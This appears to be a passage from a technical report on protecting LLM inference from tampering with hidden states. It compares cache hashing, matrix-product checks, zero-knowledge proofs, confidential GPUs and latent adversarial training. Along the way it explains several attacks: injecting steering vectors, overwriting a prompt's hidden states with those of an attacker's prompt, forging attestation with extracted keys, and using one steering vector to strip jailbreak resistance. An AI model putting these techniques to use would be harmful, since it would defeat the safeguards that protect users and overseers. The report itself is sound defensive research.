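The cache for a 1,000-token prompt is therefore about 131 MB. Yi and colleagues timed VeilKV on Llama-3.1-8B, which has these dimensions, but they used 32-bit values, which double the cache's size. For prompts of 512 to 767 tokens, or 134 to 201 MB, VeilKV took 555 milliseconds to protect the cache and 494 milliseconds to recover it. At that speed, protecting 131 MB would take roughly 0.4 to 0.5 seconds. Much of this time is spent copying the cache between the GPU and the CPU, which does the encryption.

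KV-Cloak scrambles the numbers in a cache with secret transformations instead of encrypting them. It runs on the GPU and took only about 33 milliseconds to protect a cache. Yi and colleagues worked out the transformations by sending prompts that repeated a single token, and then recovered every token from 3,000 other prompts.

Hashing each KV-cache block without a secret key is simpler. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, had vLLM save a SHA-256 hash of each finished block and check it at every reuse. The check caught all 120 bit flips they introduced. The model generated 13.80 tokens per second with the check and 13.69 without it, so any slowdown was too small to measure. But they sent one request at a time to a workstation whose CPU and GPU share memory. On an ordinary server, each check would have to copy a block,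 about 2.25 MiB for Qwen3-8B, from the GPU to the CPU.

In the main tests, flipping a single bit changed the answers to between 20% and 92% of the requests that shared the block, depending on the bit. Most of the altered answers still read normally. The hash can catch such faults, but an intruder who can rewrite both the block and its hash could get past the check. A flip after the check but before the GPU reads the block would also go unnoticed. vLLM's maintainers declined the patch in April 2026 because they didn't consider the attack plausible in current deployments.

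Even a keyed tag shows only that the data hasn't changed since someone with the key tagged it. A provider that adds a steering vector can tag the resulting attention keys and values itself.

### Checking the arithmetic

Most of a model's work consists of multiplying matrices, and Freivalds' check can test a product without recomputing it. Suppose a server claims that A × B = C. The verifier picks a random vector r and compares

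A(Br) with Cr

If they differ, C is wrong. For two n × n matrices, the check takes about 3n² multiplications, while ordinary matrix multiplication takes n³.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the server returns 51 in place of 50. If each entry of r is 0 or 1, there are four possibilities:

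| r | A(Br) | Cr | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives the general argument. Suppose D = AB − C has a non-zero entry in row j and column k. Whatever the other entries of r are, row j of Dr can be zero for at most one of the two values of r_k. One round therefore misses an error at most half the time, and 20 independent rounds miss it at most about once in a million. If the verifier instead draws the entries of r from a finite field, a set of p whole numbers whose arithmetic wraps around, one round misses an error with probability at most 1/p, or about one in two billion for a 31-bit field.

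The server must fix C before it learns r, or it could choose a wrong C that passes. The verifier must also keep using the matrices it checked. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) warns that a system could otherwise check one product and then use a different one.

*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) uses a related check to let a weak computer run an open model on an untrusted server. The server multiplies the matrices, and the customer's computer checks the results and does the remaining steps itself. When a matrix multiplies only one vector, the ordinary check takes as long as redoing the work, so Maverick does part of the calculation in advance from the public weights. It also encodes the results so that an error in one place spreads to many, and then tests a few places at random.

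A laptop with no separate GPU and a 1-gigabit-per-second connection generated 7 to 15 tokens per second with Llama 4, a 400-billion-parameter model that it couldn't run alone. Maverick converts the model to whole numbers, which changed its perplexity by at most 0.2%.

This design should catch a steering vector, although Merbaum and colleagues didn't test this. If the server adds δ to a result, that result no longer equals the product and the check fails. The server can't add δ between products either, because the customer computes those steps. The clinic owns its fine-tuned weights, so it could use Maverick, but in the fast mode the server would see patients' questions. The private mode needs a network round trip for every product, so it is practical only if the two machines are close together.

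### Proofs without the weights

Customers of a closed model can't use Maverick. A zero-knowledge proof could help them, because it can show, without revealing the weights, that a particular model produced an answer. The provider publishes a commitment, a short value that binds it to one set of weights. It then sends a proof with each answer, and the customer checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer.

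A proof of the whole calculation is much stronger than the fingerprints described earlier. If the software always picks the highest-scoring token, the proof can cover that choice at every step. A provider whose steering vector changed the wording couldn't prove the answer afterwards with the clean model, because the clean model would have produced a different answer.

These proofs used to be too slow for practical use. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports an average of 526 seconds on a 32-thread CPU to prove 16 tokens of GPT-2 Large, a small, older model. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove a run of Llama-2-7B.

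Anthropic released a much faster prototype, FlashProve, on November 2, 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes tests on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, instead reduced the work by proving only part of the calculation.

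| System | Model | Time to prove | Time to check | Share of the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 s | 2.4 s | All |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 | 17–21 s | All |
| Lim and Yong | Llama-2-70B | 1,259 s on a CPU | 46 s | 5 of 163 chunks |

*Sable* (2026), which presents another proof system, reports speeds adjusted for model size: 0.56 trillionths of a second per active parameter per token for FlashProve, and 30.2 for zkLLM on an older GPU. However, Merbaum and colleagues cite 58.8 seconds for FlashProve to prove a single next token after a 1,024-token prompt, which should take about nine seconds at 110 tokens per second. The 110-token speed may come from proving several requests together.

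FlashProve still takes about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), it also handles at most 1,024 tokens, requires a mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only some of its weights for each token), and proves computations for a whole-number version of the model. The clinic couldn't use it because Llama-3-8B isn't a mixture-of-experts model.

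The whole-number version can also prevent an honest provider from proving its answer. *FlashProve-Next* points out that a normal serving engine calculates with rounded fractions, so when two tokens are almost tied, it may pick a different one than the whole-number version does.

### Partial proofs and small changes

Partial proofs are much less likely to catch steering than the use of a cheaper model. In Lim and Yong's design, the provider commits to the hidden states at the edges of each chunk of the calculation, then proves the first and last chunks and a random sample of the others. If the provider adds a steering vector after one layer and runs the later layers normally, only one chunk is wrong, because every later chunk correctly processes the altered hidden states it receives.

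The Llama-2-70B test sampled three of the 161 middle chunks, so it would have a 3/161 (about 1.9%) chance of catching tampering in a single middle chunk. Catching it at least once with 95% probability would take 160 separate audits of the same tampering. Someone other than the provider has to choose the random sample, because a provider that generates it could retry until the sample misses the tampered chunk. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2.

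*FlashProve-Next* checks samples of the calculation that the engine actually ran, so it doesn't need a whole-number version. By default, its guarantee applies only when at least half of the computation in a category, measured by cost, is wrong, or when at least half of the tokens break the rule for picking them. It is designed to catch providers that try to save money. It explicitly doesn't protect against small changes to the output by a provider that runs the full calculation, which includes a provider that steers the model.

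A full proof shows that the provider used the committed weights, but those weights can include a steering vector stored as a bias term. Lim and Yong note that a commitment fixes particular weights, not the model's advertised name, so somebody has to confirm that those weights belong to the advertised model.

### Hardware that keeps its owner out

A trusted execution environment (TEE) isolates a program from whoever runs the machine. On a cloud server, the CPU can encrypt the memory of a whole virtual machine with keys that the host's software never receives. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends this protection to the GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that this mode encrypts and authenticates the data that passes between the CPU and the GPU, so the host can't alter it undetected.

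The protection depends on the card. The H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other H100s, so data crosses those links unencrypted when a model needs several cards. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts both. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Blackwell protects weights, activations and the KV cache throughout. If the operator moves the cache to storage outside the protected machine, it still needs authenticated encryption.

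Attestation lets a customer check the machine from a distance:

1. When the virtual machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads, called a measurement.
2. The CPU signs the measurement with a key that the customer can trace back to the manufacturer.
3. The GPU signs its own report. According to *PAL*M* (2026), this covers details such as its firmware and whether confidential mode is on.
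4. The customer checks the signatures, compares the measurement with the expected value, and only then sends any prompts.

For the clinic, this would stop the cloud company's staff from adding a hook to the running engine. They could start a different virtual machine with the hook already in it, but its measurement would differ.

Confidential mode slows the model far less than proofs do, and programs written for NVIDIA GPUs need no changes. The slowdown comes mainly from encrypted transfers and a short delay each time the CPU starts work on the GPU. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, describes the speed as close to normal for suitable workloads. Services that often swap models in and out of the GPU slow down more, according to research cited in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026).

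Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud offered H100s in this mode by September 2025. Anthropic has described a design in which only servers verified as trustworthy can read users' data, but presents it as research.

### Attacks on trusted hardware

In 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail and Battering RAM, two attacks that use an interposer, a device inserted between a server's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both exploit the way current TEEs encrypt main memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text until the key changes. In TEE.fail, the attacker works out secrets from these patterns. Battering RAM makes several addresses point to the same place in memory.

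TEE.fail can extract the key that Intel's TDX system uses to certify its attestation reports, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026). That paper also presents a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret from which the processor derives its signing keys.

An attacker who has such a key could run an ordinary server with a steering hook and sign a report that describes an untampered TEE. The clinic would see a valid signature. The H100's protection also relies on a trustworthy CPU, so the GPU's own report wouldn't be enough to protect the clinic.

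A machine's owner can install an interposer more easily than anyone else, and the owner is who a TEE is supposed to keep out. *TEE Anchor* points out that machines in closely guarded data centres are harder to attack this way. An attestation report from a large cloud company therefore deserves more trust than the same report from an unknown provider on an aggregator, who might keep the server in an office.

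### Which attackers each method stops

| Method | Network interceptor | Another customer | Host operator | Malicious model file | Approved plugin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication codes on the cache | Yes | Only changes to stored blocks | No, if the host has the key | No | No |
| Product checks by the customer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Proof of the full calculation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, unless the committed model includes its effect |
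| Confidential GPU with attestation | Yes | Only from outside the protected machine | Yes, apart from hardware attacks | Only if someone reviews the file | Only if someone reviews the software |

In the second and third rows, the customer checks the server's work against a particular model. If that model contains a backdoor, the backdoored answer is the correct result and passes the check. A confidential GPU also doesn't separate Ana from Ben when one serving engine handles both their requests. The engine runs inside the protected machine, so it could still add Ana's steering vector to Ben's request by mistake.

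### A valid report on bad software

Suppose the clinic moves its chatbot to a confidential GPU and uses a ready-made virtual machine image that includes the vllm-lens plugin. Attestation correctly identifies the software, since the measurement matches the value published with the image and every signature is valid. But the clinic hasn't checked what that software allows, and a pharmacy can still send a steering vector because the plugin accepts it in an ordinary request.

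A malicious computation graph is easier to miss. If the engine downloads the graph after the virtual machine starts, the measurement may be the same for a clean graph and one with a ShadowLogic backdoor. The clinic could put the graph's expected hash in the image and make the engine refuse any other file. The measurement would then change whenever someone changed the expected hash. This helps only if someone has already compared the graph with a trusted original.

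A measurement taken at startup also doesn't show what happens later. An attested server may be running a version of vLLM with one of the flaws that let an attacker run code. An intruder could use that flaw to install a hook in memory without changing the startup measurement.

The clinic, or an auditor it trusts, therefore has to review the image before accepting its measurement:

- They can rebuild the image from its source and calculate the expected measurement themselves. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version of the technology, lists a public tool for this.
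- They need to look for steering plugins, startup settings that allow prompt embeddings, and any code or model files that the engine loads later.
- They should check that the gateway removes steering arguments from customers' requests.

Software can enforce the result of such a review. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Google's Private AI Compute gives a server credentials only after its attestation matches reference values. Whoever sets those values has to repeat the review when the software changes, because even a routine vLLM update can add a feature that changes who can write to the hidden states.

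## What does training against activation perturbations protect?

Encryption, proofs and trusted hardware try to stop anyone from changing a model's hidden states. A developer can also train the model to behave well when its hidden states have changed. Such training could serve three goals:

- resisting a tamperer, who changes hidden states on purpose
- tolerating accidental corruption, such as a memory error or a mix-up in the cache
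- resisting hostile inputs, such as jailbreaks, which affect hidden states only through the text

The evidence is strongest for hostile inputs. It is weaker for tamperers, and there is almost none for accidental corruption.

### Latent adversarial training

In ordinary adversarial training, developers look for prompts that get unsafe responses from the model and train it to respond safely to them. In latent adversarial training, they look for changes to the hidden states instead. The method in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) alternates between two steps. Below, h stands for the hidden states the model computes for a harmful request, and g for the layers after them.

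1. The inner step keeps the weights fixed and finds the change δ that makes a harmful answer most likely:

   minimise over δ: loss(g(h + δ), harmful answer), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

2. The outer step keeps δ and adjusts the weights so that the model gives a safe answer anyway:

   minimise over the weights: loss(g(h + δ), safe answer)

An earlier version doesn't aim for a particular harmful answer. Its inner step only pushes the model away from the safe one, so both steps work on the same loss in opposite directions:

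min over the weights of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(g(h + δ), safe answer)

This is why researchers call training against activation perturbations a min-max problem. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the earlier version did about as well as theirs against some attacks and much worse against others.

The training changed the hidden states at four layers, only for the prompt tokens, and included ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it also included refusal training and similar training on the input vectors. The table shows how often five attacks succeeded.

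| Attack | Original model | Refusal training only | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another language model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| The attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Optimised string of tokens (AutoPrompt) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Optimised string of tokens (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of harmful answers, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

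The model's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and it still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their automatic judge sometimes counted failed attacks as successes, so the true attack success rates may be lower. They also found through manual testing that a question framed as history homework could still get past the defence.

The main experiments show that training against altered activations helps a model resist hostile text. They don't measure how well it resists altered activations, because none of the attacks changes a hidden state directly.

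The method also helped remove backdoors trained into a model's weights. Sheshadri and colleagues tested it on five such models without using the triggers. In one model, a safety score for answers to triggered prompts rose from −12.9 to −8.7 with standard training, and to 2.7 with latent adversarial training added. The clinic could use this method on a downloaded model if it had a rough idea of the harmful behaviour to train against. The experiments didn't cover architectural backdoors, whose steering vectors could be longer than any δ used in training.

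### What the bound leaves out

The length of the change, ‖δ‖, is its L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The developer chooses the limit ε by trying several values. Without a limit, the inner step could always find a change that ruins the answer, and the model would learn nothing useful.

Nothing enforces the limit ε on perturbation size once the model is running. An attacker with a hook can add a vector ten times as long as ε, or add one at a layer that the training didn't cover. The attacker can also change the hidden states of tokens in the answer, which Sheshadri and colleagues didn't perturb during training.

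An attacker with full write access can even overwrite the whole state. Suppose a patient asks the clinic's chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe with aspirin. The attacker runs the same model on a prompt of equal length that tells it to recommend one brand. The attacker then replaces the patient's hidden states after layer 16 with the ones from this run, and does the same for each new token. From layer 17 onwards, the model reads only the copied states, so it computes exactly what it would compute for the attacker's prompt. Training can't prevent this unless the model would also reject the attacker's prompt if someone typed it.

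Training could still protect against attackers with full access who want dangerous knowledge that the model no longer has. Fort's attack could force the model to write a particular text, but the attacker would already need to know that text. When Che and colleagues tested whether tampering could recover removed knowledge, they used the same change for every question so that it couldn't contain the answer to any particular one.

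### Attackers with limited access

The overwriting objection doesn't apply to every attacker who can affect activations. Many of the attackers described earlier can make only some changes, although the length of δ often describes their limits poorly.

| Attacker | What limits the change | Does a maximum length describe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer who has to pass checks on hidden states | The tolerance of the checks | Yes |
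| Intruder on a server whose owner replays answers | Normal differences between honest runs | Roughly |
| Caller who can set only the strength of an operator's steering vector | The vector's direction | Only if the operator caps the strength |
| Caller who sends prompt embeddings | Access only to the input layer | No |
| Attacker who flips one bit | Only one number changes | No, because that number may become huge |

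A developer could combine training with checking to defend against the volunteer and the intruder. A check would force the attacker to keep δ small, and training would make the model less sensitive to small changes. The developer could then set ε from the check's tolerance instead of by trial and error.

The volunteer attack by Shi and colleagues is a hard test for this kind of training. It made models stop before answering, even though it changed the hidden states by less than 1%. A model trained only on harmful requests may learn to keep refusing under attack, but that wouldn't teach it to finish a maths problem. The developer would have to include ordinary tasks in the adversarial training.

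### How aligned models respond to noise

In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) added random noise to one layer at a time as a model wrote its response. They tested every layer of 12 open models on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. Without noise, the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B almost always refused.

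For each model, the table gives the attack's success rate at the single layer where it worked best and the share of requests for which it worked at at least one layer. Gu and colleagues also tested a stronger attack that uses gradients to choose the direction in which to change the activations.

| Model | Random noise, best layer | Random noise, any layer | Gradient, best layer | Gradient, any layer |
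|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 45% | 89% | 74% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41% | 96% | 82% | 99% |

The "any layer" figures make the models look weaker than they are. The attacker gets 28 or 32 attempts at each request, and one wrong verdict from the judge is enough to record a success. The judge, QwQ-32B, agreed with human labels on only 79 of 100 answers. It may also count weak answers as successes, since the paper's example of a steered answer is one sentence that announces a guide but gives no instructions.

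Gu and colleagues describe the changes as minor, but their formula makes them large. It rescales the noise so that its numbers have the same average and spread as those of the hidden state. For a hidden state of d numbers, the length of the rescaled noise δ' is therefore

‖δ'‖² = d · (average² + variance) = ‖h‖²

The noise has the same norm as the hidden state, more than 100 times the relative size of the changes Shi and colleagues used. The result shows that large random noise often breaks refusals, which matters for an attacker who can use a hook to change activations. It provides little evidence about an attacker who has to stay within a tight tolerance.

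The direction of the noise also matters. The best-layer rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 42%, 56% and 65% with three random seeds. An attacker who can see the answers could try several random vectors and keep the best one.

### Training with the noise

Gu and colleagues' defence, Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training, is simpler than latent adversarial training because it has no inner step. It adds the same kind of random noise at the layers where attacks had worked, and trains the model to give its original answer. Training takes only 20 steps. They then average the new weights with the original ones:

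final weights = λ · trained weights + (1 − λ) · original weights

They choose the largest λ, up to 0.5, that keeps accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, within five percentage points of the original. The attack success rates below are for the best layer, measured on held-out examples from their collection of successful attacks. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

| Model | λ | Attack success | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
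|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.5 | 60% → 28% | 76% → 75% | 72% → 68% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.5 | 36% → 13% | 91% → 87% | 84% → 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.1 | 35% → 30% | 82% → 79% | 78% → 78% |

The defence cut the attack success rate by more than half for two models but barely helped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. That model kept 90% of its original weights, probably because a larger share of the trained weights would have reduced its accuracy too much. The loss of usefulness was small partly because Gu and colleagues chose λ to limit it.

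Results also varied on harmful requests from outside the collection. On 420 other AdvBench requests, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 7.4% to 1.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 45.5% to 44.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is unclear whether these tests included noise.

### Stronger attacks than those in training

Gu and colleagues didn't test their defence against their own gradient attack. Before the training, that attack succeeded twice as often as random noise on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with each applied at its most effective layer. The table above therefore probably overstates the protection against an attacker who has a copy of the model.

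Che and colleagues ran a harder test of latent adversarial training. They trained versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget biology that could help someone make a weapon, a process called unlearning, then tried to recover the knowledge with prompts, changes to activations, and changes to weights. The scores below are accuracy on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge, so lower is better. Guessing gives 25%, and the original model scored 70%.

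| Training method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| TAR, which trains against fine-tuning | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Adding latent adversarial training made RMU worse in every column. Sheshadri and colleagues had found the opposite on Zephyr-7B. After they retrained the model repeatedly on two examples of the forgotten text, it scored 50.3% with RMU alone and 43.0% with latent adversarial training added. The two groups used different models and settings, and Che and colleagues report the worst result from a range of tampering attacks. The results suggest that the benefit depends heavily on the training setup.

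TAR resisted tampering best, but the model could barely hold a conversation after the training, and the model's score on a conversation test fell from 0.78 to 0.12. Shared tests that measure both harm and usefulness would make such trade-offs easier to compare, and *TamperBench* (2026) offers a toolkit for this.

Che and colleagues also tested nine existing versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including one from Sheshadri and colleagues' project that had undergone latent adversarial training. Tampering could jailbreak every safety-trained version, and fine-tuning worked especially well.

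### Accidental corruption

Gu and colleagues' training might help with hardware faults and software bugs, since random noise looks more like an accident than an attack. They measured refusals of harmful requests under noise, but the clinic mainly needs its chatbot to keep giving correct medical answers when its hidden states are slightly wrong. The study's usefulness scores don't measure that.

Real accidents also differ from this noise. Random changes as small as rounding differences did little harm in Shi and colleagues' tests, even without special training. A flipped bit affects only one number. A cache mix-up like the one in *BlockJack* gives the model normal values that belong to another patient, and no training could teach it to recognize them as wrong. Error-correcting memory and checks on cache blocks suit these problems better than training does.

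### Perturbations as a test for unknown prompts

Another argument for measuring robustness to activation changes applies even when nobody outside the company can reach the model's activations. Evaluators can't try every possible prompt, so the worst behaviour they find is only a lower limit on how badly the model could behave. Tampering with activations or weights stresses a model more than prompts do, so a model that withstands it might also withstand prompts that nobody has thought of yet. Che and colleagues compare this with structural engineering, where a building has to withstand loads several times greater than expected.

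They tested this on 65 models, made up of checkpoints from different stages of training with eight unlearning methods, plus one public model. Each faced five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks. The activation attack added a single perturbation of limited norm to the layer 5 activations, at the tokens of a fixed introduction that came before every question. For each model, they compared how much unlearned knowledge each tampering attack recovered with how much the best prompt attack did.

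*Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of the study, lists the correlations from one of its charts. A correlation of 1 would mean that a tampering attack perfectly predicts the best prompt attack, and 0 would mean that it has no predictive value.

| Tampering attack | Correlation with the best prompt attack | Share of prompt attacks it outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the input vectors | 0.58 | 54% |
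| Changing hidden states | 0.66 | 72% |
| Pruning (removing the least important weights) | 0.87 | 20% |
| Fine-tuning on harmless text | 0.84 | 51% |
| Fine-tuning to recover the knowledge | −0.16 | 98% |

The summary is a weak source for exact figures, but the pattern agrees with the positive correlations that Che and colleagues themselves report for the first four attacks. They also found that the better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of 65 models, so it is useful as a cautious upper estimate of how well prompt attacks work.

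A correlation of 0.66 means that the hidden-state attack accounts for about 44% of the variation between models (0.66²). Pruning and harmless fine-tuning predicted better, so the case for using tampering as a proxy doesn't depend on activations in particular. A developer who has the weights can run all of these tests. *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk about the study, uses pruning as its main example of a proxy for prompt attacks that the evaluator might not know about.

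Tampering attacks also revealed some information that prompt attacks didn't. Che and colleagues predicted each model's worst result from its results under three other attacks. Allowing tampering attacks among the three raised the accuracy of the prediction from 0.77 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect. It didn't improve predictions of the average result under prompt attacks.

The proxy was less reliable in tests that differed more from the original. With a private set of prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, the correlations were weaker, and fine-tuning matched or beat the prompts on 60 of the 65 models. Success at recovering the forgotten biology poorly predicted performance on the institute's own biology test. Across the nine models in the jailbreak tests, tampering success did not clearly correlate with the success of ordinary prompt attacks, but it did correlate with that of Cascade,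 a multi-message attack. All the models came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and many were snapshots of the same training run, so the 65 models provide less evidence than 65 independent ones would.

A test of resistance to hidden-state changes can stop predicting resistance to prompt attacks once developers train for it. A model trained to withstand one kind of hidden-state change could pass the test and still fail against new prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues' results against prompt attacks are therefore better evidence for latent adversarial training than any correlation between the two kinds of test.

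### Training activations to ignore hostile text

Activation consistency training is aimed directly at hostile inputs. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced it with pairs of prompts. One prompt is plain, and the other contains the same request wrapped in misleading text, such as a jailbreak or a user's wrong opinion. The training adjusts the weights to reduce

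loss = average over layers and tokens of ‖h(wrapped prompt) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²

where h₀ comes from a frozen copy of the original model. The loss covers only the tokens at the end that both prompts share. The model learns to reach the start of its answer in nearly the same state as if the misleading text weren't there. It needs no list of approved answers, because the original model's own behaviour on the plain prompt is the target.

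Irpan and colleagues first tested the idea by copying the plain prompt's hidden states into a run on the wrapped prompt. On Gemma 2 2B, this raised how often the model resisted the user's wrong suggestion from 49% to 86% of questions. Overwriting attacks use the same operation for harmful purposes. The trained version worked on models up to Gemini 2.5 Flash, but training the model to produce the same output text for both prompts stopped more jailbreaks.

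Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, tested five models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Activation consistency training reduced the success rate of fixed jailbreaks to 4% or less on four of the five. They then trained a separate attacker model against each defended model. This attacker succeeded nearly every time on the undefended versions and almost never on three of the models with activation training. Training on output text protected against it much less reliably. Activation training lowered MMLU scores by a few points.

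Protection against prompt injection was less complete. On GPT-OSS-20B, the trained attacker still succeeded 37.0% of the time against the model given activation training and 57.4% against the one given output training. Neither method withstood the attacker on Gemma-4-E4B-it. The clinic could reasonably use activation consistency training to make its chatbot less likely to follow instructions hidden in a pasted leaflet, but it would still need other protections.

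Shah and colleagues also found that much of the defence that training gave against jailbreaks came from a shift along roughly a single direction in the hidden states at the point where the answer begins. Adding a vector in that direction to the undefended model made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the defended model made it comply again. Anyone with write access at that point could therefore remove much of the protection with one steering vector, even though the same model had withstood an attacker trained specifically to defeat it with text.
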